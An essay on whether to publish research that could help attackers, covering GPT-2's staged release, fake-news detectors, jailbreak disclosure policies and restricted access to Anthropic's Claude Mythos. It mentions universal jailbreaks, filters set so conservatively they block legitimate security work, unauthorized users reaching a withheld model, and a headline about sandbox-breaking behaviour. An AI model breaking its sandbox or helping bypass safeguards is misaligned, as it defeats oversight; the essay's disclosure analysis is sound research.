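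Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) suggest in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that attackers might have the advantage because exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending against every way of exploiting it. One person with an accessible tool can make a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of a real person), while the defence may need several organisations to work together and keep adapting. However, they say the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

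AI may also let more people use published results that they could not have discovered themselves. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious people of otherwise average ability. If a model can explain a paper and write the missing code, leaving out the code protects less than it did in 2020. But an attacker must also want to attack. David Manheim, who founded a risk research group, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. That limit does not apply to fraud, which many people are willing to commit.

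By 2026 some researchers were treating the lack of a patch as a reason to withhold specific material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), lists "patchability" among the factors that should govern release. It treats attacks on open-weight models as especially risky because nobody can patch every copy. It recommends publishing overall results and broad categories of attack. Whether to publish anything more depends mainly on whether it would only document a weakness or would materially reduce the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it.

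*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is similarly selective. Its proposed safeguards include proportionate controls on releasing "exceptionally dangerous procedural information". It also warns that broad suppression could impede medicine, since a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy. These proposals are much narrower than a general rule of publishing less, and closer to publishing the warning while restricting the method.

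### Where the argument is weakest

Social weaknesses may typically be harder to fix than software flaws, but that average gives little guidance about a particular paper, which may describe a weakness that a few banks could fix by changing a form. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging a line of research together with the methods likely to grow out of it, because a model too clumsy for fraud today may have a successor that could be used for it. This is sensible, but it requires predicting several years of other people's work, and a pessimistic enough prediction could rule out publishing almost anything.

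Their framework sets aside the wider benefits of science, and some security benefits are also easy to overlook. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), security researchers overwhelmingly support open work on privacy tools that criminals can misuse, because the same functions protect dissidents, journalists and victims of abuse.

The weakest assumption in the case for publishing less is that publication gives attackers something they lack. Kirsch thought that the thieves in 2019 had used a product already on sale. If so, withholding a new paper on speech synthesis that spring would not have stopped them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) raises this objection more generally in its criticism of a 2023 analysis of open models and cybersecurity. The analysis offered no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks by helping people write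 malware, and it did not compare the models with what an attacker could find on the internet or get from a closed model. A lack of evidence does not show that a technology is safe, particularly a new one, but nobody can estimate the attack multiplier without that comparison.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate which sources AI search engines cite, is an example of this point in practice. The researchers published partly because they expected their measurements to help defenders more than manipulators, and partly because companies already sell related services. They withheld their templates for generating content. If they are right about the market, the measurements probably have a multiplier close to 1, while free templates could raise it by saving newcomers the price of the service.

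Shevlane and Dafoe have two replies to the claim that attackers would have the knowledge anyway. First, they consider the full range of attackers, since a government running a propaganda campaign may employ its own AI researchers but a petty fraudster does not. Second, and more controversially, they think researchers should ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

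Whether silence does less harm than publishing can depend on whether other groups also stay silent. For the social weakness in the break-even calculation, with an attack multiplier of 3, silence does less harm only if the secret would last more than 3.6 months. Suppose ten groups are close to the same result and each expects another to publish within a month. Each can reasonably conclude that it might as well publish. But if all ten held back, and attackers then needed 18 months to find the result themselves, silence would do twice the harm of a secret that lasts, compared with 2.8 times for publishing.

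The reply works for anyone who can set a rule for many researchers, such as a funder or a conference. It is less convincing for a doctoral student acting alone. If she holds back and the other nine groups publish, she gives up a paper and delays attackers by a month.

Someone also has to decide what to withhold, and may do it badly. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, and so have a motive to see publication as dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes limiting this problem with a panel that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study, and an outside expert. A public log would record what kinds of material the panel had withheld, who signed the decision, and when they would reconsider it. Outsiders could use the log to challenge a restriction, but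 they would have to do so without seeing the material.

### The facts it depends on

Whether researchers should publish less therefore depends on several factual claims, which could be true of one weakness and false of another:

- Publication gives attackers something they would otherwise lack for a long time. If they can already buy it, withholding a paper achieves little.
- Institutions adapt slowly. If companies adopted a procedure within six months that stopped 60% of attacks, the break-even multiplier over three years would be 2, compared with 1.07 in the social case above.
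- Warnings protect few people or make them doubt honest callers. If people who hear a warning reject more fakes and still trust genuine calls, the objection about burden loses most of its force.
- Published attacks do not attract enough people to work on defences.
- Enough researchers would hold back for the secret to last. One group that publishes can undo the restraint of all the others.

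## The case for publishing anyway

Many researchers who publish results that could help attackers know that no patch will follow, but still think publication makes people safer. They expect attackers to get the method sooner or later, so they want defenders to start early on defences that may take years to build. Some arguments for this position apply only if the full method is public, while others would apply equally if researchers published only a warning.

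### What a warning can achieve

Even when a flaw can't be patched, people who know about it can change what they rely on. A finance clerk who knows that software can copy a voice can stop accepting a voice as proof when money is involved. The clerk needs only the warning to do this, and the software's training code would not help. Matt Blaze published a flaw in master-keyed locks in 2003, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where researchers value letting users decide for themselves what to rely on.

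OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, partly in the hope that the delay would give the public time to get used to mistrusting what they read a little more, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Shevlane and Dafoe count that mistrust as a drawback, but some readers probably needed more of it. When Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to rate articles that GPT-2 had written, many who noticed errors or missing sources still rated the story as credible because it seemed plausible. The study doesn't show whether a warning would have changed their ratings.

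Another argument is that institutions rarely act until somebody demonstrates a weakness in public, as with the American power companies and their spare transformers. Such examples probably exaggerate the pattern, because a bank that quietly changed its procedures after a private email would leave no public record.

Even if the pattern is real, a researcher can demonstrate an attack without publishing the method. She could release a recording of a cloned voice getting past a named bank's checks, report how often this worked, and keep the software private. But outsiders may not believe a claim they cannot test. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some AI researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI let four universities and institutes study the model before its full release, through legal agreements or a secure interface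 for generating text. Letting a few outsiders test an attack in a similar way might convince a bank without giving everyone the method.

Silence can also protect whoever is responsible for a weakness. As long as nobody publishes a test, a bank that accepts a voice as proof of identity avoids awkward questions, and so does a company that sells voice copying without checking whose voice a customer uploads. Shevlane and Dafoe, who lean towards restraint, accept that outsiders need some view of the projects inside AI laboratories to hold the laboratories to account, and that openness provides it. But accountability depends more on publishing names and results than on publishing methods. If a company disputes the finding, an auditor or a court can examine the method in private.

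### The dispute over GPT-2

The teams that released text generators in 2019 wanted to publish much more than a warning. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February but released only the smallest of four versions, because it worried that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training.

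Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it, and put the weights online. *OpenGPT-2* explains that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to replicate. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

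OpenAI had called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and Gokaslan drew on the same field to criticise it. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. Software vendors use that month to write a patch, but nobody was writing one for text generators, so the comparison does not show how long a delay should last. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also intended to publish a replication but changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers.

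Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that these models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model called CTRL, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they were a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, in which researchers need access to tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them. Before the release, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, which was then developing norms for publishing AI research, and outside members of its own ethics council.

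Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student who led the work on the fake-news generator Grover, gave the fullest defence of release in his essay for The Gradient, *Why We Released Grover*. He offered three reasons. First, the danger was limited at the time, because neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write a whole article as well as a person, and a propagandist would still have to work hard to keep the output on message. Second, the largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary would probably build a bigger one. Third, researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences. He argued that an online demonstration with restricted access would either fail to stop malicious use or hold back the defenders.

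Some details of these releases do not fit the arguments well. Zellers thought real adversaries would need a model they could control, and Salesforce advertised CTRL mainly for its control codes, keywords that let a user set the style and content of the text. Zellers himself at first shared his largest weights only with research teams he approved. By the time of his essay he had approved more than 30, but he found the checks slow and disliked having made up the rules alone. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would encourage reproducible research and discourage people from releasing attacks before there were defences. He suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to make a model's weights public.

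### What became of the feared harms

By November 2019 OpenAI had found minimal evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign of anyone writing code to carry it out, and the people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention to the original announcement had prompted the discussion, which suggests that publicly withholding a model can attract people interested in misusing it.

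The monitoring could not rule out misuse by skilled groups, because governments and organised criminals do not plan their operations on open forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. In 2026, The Decoder concluded that the feared harms "never materialized", probably in part because alternatives were already available. This is a journalist's judgement and is not based on a count of incidents.

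The episode is weaker support for full publication than it first appears. If Zellers was right that the models were too crude to do much damage, they would have done little damage whether or not researchers published them. The GPT-2 case is therefore better evidence of whether OpenAI judged the danger correctly than of how to handle a dangerous result. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI did when, in 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release after the model had found thousands of serious software flaws.

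*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far as evidence of safety, because the models are improving quickly. This goes slightly too far. Years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety for models that people have already had time to misuse, though much weaker evidence for a model that can do things its predecessors could not.

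### Attackers who could build it themselves

The replications support the claim that capable attackers can often get a method without its inventors' help. By the end of 2019, OpenAI had also decided that secrecy would no longer work for GPT-2, because motivated people could reproduce the large version from its description and the smaller models.

But replicating GPT-2 was easy partly because other researchers had been open. Brown students Gokaslan and Cohen adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. Without that code, they would have had more work to do, and so would an attacker. Some of what attackers "could do anyway" is therefore a result of earlier decisions to publish.

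Solaiman and colleagues divided attackers into people with little skill or money, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups, such as those that governments sponsor. The argument from replication is convincing for the well-funded groups. For people with less skill, OpenAI was more worried about an easy-to-use service that would let them produce fake text in bulk, as an app had let them make deepfakes.

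Less capable attackers can matter a lot to the break-even calculation. If, for illustration, 90% of attacks come from groups that already have the method, and publication triples the attacks by everyone else, total attacks would rise by 20%. That is well above the 7% that cancels the benefit of publishing in the social case. With the same tripling, publishing would do less harm than a lasting secret only if the groups that already had the method accounted for more than about 96% of attacks.

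However, secrets do not always last. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. If publishing would triple attacks but the secret would last only 12 days, silence does slightly more harm than publishing, even in the social case, because defenders lose their early start. A researcher who shares weights with 30 teams has to consider how likely it is that one of them will leak the weights.

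If attackers already know about an attack, publishing it would do little harm. That is not in itself a reason to publish, so the case for publishing also needs an argument that it would do some good.

### Using a generator to catch its own output

Zellers's third reason is a benefit that seems to require publishing the method itself, not only a warning. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained several detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested them on 8,000 more. Guessing would have been right half the time. The best detector built from another model was right 73% of the time, while one built from Grover was right 92% of the time. Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing strong generators is critical, because without them people would have little defence against fake articles.

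The 92% accuracy depended on favourable conditions. The detector started from a copy of Grover saved late in the same training run that produced the generator, so the two models were closely related. It was also as large as the generator, and accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger. With only a few of the generator's articles to train on, a detector did no better than guessing, though adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. However, Grover recognised GPT-2's articles 96% of the time without any training on them, according to The Gradient.

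OpenAI's results partly contradicted the claim that the best detector is the generator itself. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text and has a different design from GPT-2. It identified the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa consistently detected generated text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size.

To train a detector like this, a researcher needs samples of the generator's text but not its weights. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples from all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, partly to help people train detectors. A team that worries about its generator can do the same. Samples do not cover everything, though, because an attacker can train a generator further on a particular kind of text. When OpenAI did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one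 simple detector fell from about 84% to 76%. Defenders who have the weights can make such versions themselves and train detectors on their output. This is the best argument for giving defenders more than samples, but it is not a reason to give the weights to anyone else.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that attackers can also use a detector to filter their output, as the Grover team did. OpenAI accepted that its detector could help people evade detection, but released the code to support research. The problem is worse with Grover, because anyone who downloads the generator can turn it into a detector with some further training. A platform can keep its own detector private, which stops attackers from filtering their output with it for a time.

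A detector that misses most machine-written text can still be useful to a platform. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that Grover missed most of the text it generated, but almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. If such a detector had an independent 1% chance of catching each post, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one in a campaign of 500. The platform could then investigate the accounts involved. A scammer who calls a family once gives a detector only one chance, so even a detector with a good overall detection rate may not protect that family.

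All of these figures come from tests on the text generators of 2019, so they don't show how well detectors work on the much more capable systems of 2026. None of the tests included cloned voices or video. The accuracy of OpenAI's simplest detector fell from 88% on the smallest version of GPT-2 to 74% on the largest. Solaiman and colleagues expected that a good enough generator would eventually write text that no detector could tell from human writing by its content. They recommended that platforms also track how long a user takes to write something and how many accounts share an internet address, which platforms can do without access to the generator.

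### Resilience instead of scarcity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument against relying on secrecy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the institute, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping a capability out of most people's hands. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

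This argument is about what governments should do, but it also applies to publication. If the only protection against a cloned voice is that few people have the software, one leak removes that protection. A rule that clerks must call back before sending money works no matter who has the software. It would also have worked against a human mimic, who may have been behind the 2019 fraud.

Stephen Downes, in a short commentary on the follow-up, lists their other objections to extraordinary interventions. Such measures restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government processes. The first two objections apply fairly well to a rule against publishing attack research, since most of the people it restricted would never have attacked anyone.

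The main objection, as Downes describes it, is that resilience requires action and spending by many more people than nonproliferation does. A few laboratories can withhold a model, but thousands of banks would have to change their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They blame slow and rigid government, and the fact that interventions aimed at AI companies are easier to justify than those aimed at society at large. They warn that governments that do not invest soon may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. In a set of slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan was fairly optimistic, describing society as "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, with work still to do.

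Resilience makes publication safer only once someone has built it. Calling on banks to adopt a better procedure doesn't change the break-even multiplier until they adopt it. Building resilience also mostly requires knowing what attackers can do, which is a stronger reason to publish the warning than to publish the tool. Investing in resilience is also compatible with withholding. Keeping a voice-cloning script off the internet takes a researcher very little effort, and even if that delays attackers by only six months, banks can use the time to prepare.

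### What would have to be true

The case for publishing a warning depends on whether people who hear it will change what they rely on without becoming so suspicious that they reject honest callers. It also depends on whether institutions that ignored private warnings will respond to public ones.

The case for publishing the full method depends on further claims. Either attackers who could not have obtained the method on their own account for only a few per cent of the harm, or the method was about to become public anyway. Defenders must be able to use the method to build a defence that they could not build from samples or a private copy, and that defence must keep working after attackers have studied the method. Somebody must also put the defence into use within months. Unless several of these claims hold for a particular result, publishing it in full probably helps attackers more than defenders.

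## The case for publishing the warning and restricting the method

Researchers can often warn that an attack is possible without publishing the method. This gives defenders most of what they need while withholding most of what attackers need. A researcher can accept both the arguments for publishing, which are strongest for the warning, and the arguments for publishing less, which are strongest for code, tools and weights.

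The break-even calculation shows what publishing only a warning could gain. Suppose that publishing everything about a social weakness would make attacks 50% more frequent, while a bare warning would make them 3% more frequent by giving a few criminals the idea. In both cases, the same weak fix stops a fifth of attacks after 24 months. Full publication then does 1.4 times as much harm as keeping the weakness secret permanently, and the warning does 0.96 times as much. These inputs are assumptions, and the warning's advantage over secrecy depends on defenders losing nothing by not having the method. If the fix stopped only a tenth of attacks because defenders lacked some of the details, the warning would do about as much harm as secrecy.

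Some warnings can't be separated from the method. Analysts found that terrorists could beat the fingerprint checks at the American border by spoiling their prints, and they could hardly have announced that weakness without revealing how to exploit it. Researchers can warn about cloned voices while withholding the code, though this protects people less once AI models can write that code.

### Ways to hold back the method

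The simplest way to restrict the method is to delay publishing it. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. When there is no patch, a researcher has to tie the date to something else, such as banks changing their payment rules, and nobody announces when enough banks have done so.

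Redaction means publishing a finding without its most useful details. Transluce may withhold some of the exact inputs that defeat a model, partly so it can check later whether the developer has fixed the whole problem.

As with GPT-2, outsiders cannot check details that are withheld. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company publishes a hash of each finding's details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that they have not changed. A matching hash does not show that the finding was correct or important. The check also works only if the details are eventually published, which may never be safe for an unpatchable weakness.

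Tiered access gives the sensitive parts only to vetted people, as the Grover team did with its weights and as biologists do with some protein-design data. Researchers can also release defensive tools first, or only the output of a dangerous tool. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or a security alert. Someone who can ask such a product to repair their own code still can't ask it to attack anyone else's.

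### Transluce's rules

Transluce's policy turns this position into rules. Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability, with early notice to the developer and the 60-day limit, only if it meets three conditions. A technical fix must be feasible, the flaw must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, and it must meaningfully help malicious people cause concrete harm in the near term. The category includes ordinary security holes and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of forbidden request.

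Read literally, the definition excludes a jailbreak that helps people make weapons if developers have no feasible fix, even if it meets the other two conditions. The jailbreak would then count as a behavioural flaw, like flattery or manipulation, and Transluce handles those case by case. In practice, the exception for information hazards would probably cover it.

When a vulnerability has no fix, Transluce can disclose it sooner or withhold details, depending on who could use them. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions and the developer can't soon stop it, waiting 60 days leaves users uninformed. Publishing lets them choose another product and gives criminals little help. If a model with open weights will explain how to make a chemical weapon, publishing the prompt that works mainly helps attackers, so Transluce may withhold it or tell the developer more than it tells the public.

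Other exceptions are unrelated to danger. Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that has retaliated against researchers, or that does not promise to leave good-faith researchers alone. It may also sign confidentiality agreements in return for closer access to a system, which may prevent it from following its own policy. An outsider could then struggle to tell whether Transluce was silent because it judged a finding dangerous or because a contract required it.

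### Flaws that several developers share

Transluce may also warn other developers when it believes that a flaw transfers to their systems. It first has to identify them, which CERT/CC could not do for image classifiers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes infrastructure for such warnings, and cites jailbreaks that work on several companies' models as a reason for urgency. Its 34 authors work in machine learning, software security, law, social science and policy.

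Longpre and Appel want researchers to report flaws on a standard form that records the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. When the flaw lies in a model's answers, the researcher would add how often the bad answer appears. Longpre and Appel also want developers to run reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, and to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Some companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering", and a broad reading of that phrase can deter people from looking for flaws.

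The Disclosure Coordination Center would send these reports beyond the model's developer, to suppliers of training data, sites that host models, app developers and government agencies. It would also handle requests to delay public disclosure further. Because each report contains a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it, the Center could publish the description early and send the instructions only to organisations that need them.

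The proposal has two problems when no fix exists. Developers could keep asking for extensions, and each would delay the decision about what to tell the public. If the flaw affects many systems, the instructions would also have to go to many recipients, any of whom might leak them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic took this approach with a whole model. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which would use the model to find and fix flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

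The warning was fairly detailed. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Maintainers had already patched both. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only hashes of the details until a fix was ready.

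Programmers could patch each of these flaws, but the ability to find more would remain. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Restricting the model could give maintainers at most that much time, so the value of the restriction depended on how many flaws they could repair before then.

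Repairs were slow from the start. In the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day deadline remained and that its count probably missed some fixes. Meanwhile, companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool built on a less capable public model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code.

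Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 flaws, up from 421 about eight weeks earlier. At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent most of the reports without an independent check and some describe no real flaw. Even so, a flaw that goes unpatched for years poses much the same problem as one that can't be patched.

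Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Garrity had already complained in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the two counts did not match and that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. The increase of 15 therefore probably understates the repairs. But even by the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them.

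VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributed to Anthropic. This might mean that withholding details worked, or that few of the flaws were worth exploiting.

Withholding the model also mattered only if others could not do the same work. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's own tests, reported by The Decoder, showed a moderate lead in reproducing known flaws, at 83% against 67% for its previous model. The lead in exploiting flaws was much larger. On a set of Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and the older model wrote two. If those figures are right, the restriction hindered attackers who needed a finished exploit much more than those who only needed to locate a flaw.

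### From one closed circle to several tiers

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model with filters that redirected some high-risk requests to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic set the filters conservatively, so they would also block some legitimate security work. Members of Project Glasswing could move to Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

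In August Anthropic let business customers run Claude Security on Mythos 5, which gave them findings and suggested patches without direct use of the model. In October it opened three tiers of access, Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and began moving Glasswing members to the highest. By late November vetted organisations could use the newest model, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, while the public could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

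Models kept getting better at finding flaws in the meantime. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models read old source code containing 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some newer models remembered the older bugs from training, which exaggerates the trend. On the nine bugs that no model remembered, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

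Repairs still help. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Help Net Security that each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, so defenders who finish fixing the bugs one model finds may have to start again with the next.

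Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will aim to share details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. A maintainer making progress can get 14 more days. Maintainers are already behind, but keeping a flaw secret helps less if others are likely to find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with each project before sending large numbers of reports, which may matter more to a volunteer than the deadline.

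### Who is inside, and who decides

The most obvious objection to restricted access is that it excludes most people. A lawyer writing in Mint, an Indian newspaper, called Anthropic's restraint responsible but worried about smaller developers, whose software is just as likely to contain serious flaws. He also saw a sovereignty problem, because countries such as India rely on software they do not control, and foreign companies were now cataloguing its weaknesses with tools that Indians could not use.

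Anthropic replies that fixing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. This is a good reply for patchable flaws, because a family in Delhi benefits when Google repairs Chrome, whether or not an Indian company has access to Mythos. The reply works badly for weaknesses without a patch. If a few large banks get early notice of a voice-cloning technique and change their procedures, their own customers are safer, but scammers can move on to other banks.

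Anthropic has widened access to the model several times. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, and it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Giving people the model's results instead of the model is the most promising way to reach that many. A similar approach for voice cloning might let any bank submit its telephone procedure and receive a list of the steps a cloned voice could pass.

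Restricting access also requires someone to choose who gets it. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets AI companies limit dangerous capabilities while making money from them. A company that sells access has some reason to exaggerate the danger or to favour good customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does publish reasons for refusing an applicant. Anthropic considers whether it can verify the applicant's identity, whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the work mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier of access.

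The US government also has a say in who gets the highest tier of access, since it works with Anthropic to review each new organisation. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners on 12 June because of American export controls. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign hospital that relied on Mythos 5 for its defences would have lost it overnight because of a US government decision.

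In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. Six months later Anthropic was still doing the vetting itself. An independent body would remove the commercial motive, but it would still have to refuse some people, and they would be unable to see what was withheld from them. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic was asking the public to "trust us" would apply to any gatekeeper that kept its evidence secret.

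### Attention and leaks

As Bostrom pointed out, attackers can gain from a warning even without the method. The writer in Mint argued that Anthropic had made itself a target by announcing that it held thousands of unpatched flaws. Weeks earlier, a wrong setting had exposed nearly 3,000 of its internal documents, and days later it had accidentally published over half a million lines of its own source code.

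Anthropic's ledger gives attackers little useful information. It shows only a hash and a date until the maintainer receives the report, and then adds the status, the discovery date and severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the deadline passes. Attackers could learn more from the general announcement that an AI model could find serious flaws in software that people had tested for decades. Anyone with a good enough model could then try the same thing. Nobody has measured how many attackers first learned this from Anthropic.

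When the weakness is in an institution, the equivalent precaution is to leave out its name. If a cloned voice had passed a bank's identity checks, naming the bank would put more pressure on it to change, but would also tell scammers which bank to target.

Restricted material also leaks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. Two weeks later they still had access but had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

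The restriction is still useful, because a few curious people with access are much less dangerous than everyone having it. Anthropic also runs the model on computers it controls or monitors, so it can cut off a user it identifies, which it could not do if the weights had leaked. But the risk of a breach grows with the number of members. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 87%. Admitting more defenders addresses the complaint about fairness but makes a breach more likely, which is another reason to share results instead of access.

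### Too many alarms

A warning also takes up defenders' time. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (2026), security researcher Shubham Shah complained that AI-assisted researchers were now promoting in the mainstream press flaws that few attackers could use in practice. He fears that defenders who spend their weekends on these flaws will respond more slowly when a dangerous one appears. He suggests deciding whether to raise the alarm by how likely a flaw is to lead to mass compromise and how easy it is to exploit.

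Shah gives no measurements, and his example shows such judgements can go wrong. His team found a flaw in the Java programming platform by 22 September but did not report it to Oracle, which maintains Java, because it affected a limited set of chips and was tricky to exploit. The flaw later made headlines under the name java4shell. Shah thinks the publicity was excessive, but he also regrets staying silent. A private report to Oracle would not have burdened security staff around the world.

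Private reports can also wear maintainers out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 19 of the 34 he had analysed were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's model also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws that both it and the maintainers had rated by September, it called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. When most reports are labelled urgent, the label doesn't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

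A weakness without a patch takes up as much of security staff's attention as a software flaw they can patch, but leaves them with less to do about it. A warning about such a weakness is therefore easier to justify when it includes an action the recipient can take, such as calling back on a known number before sending money.

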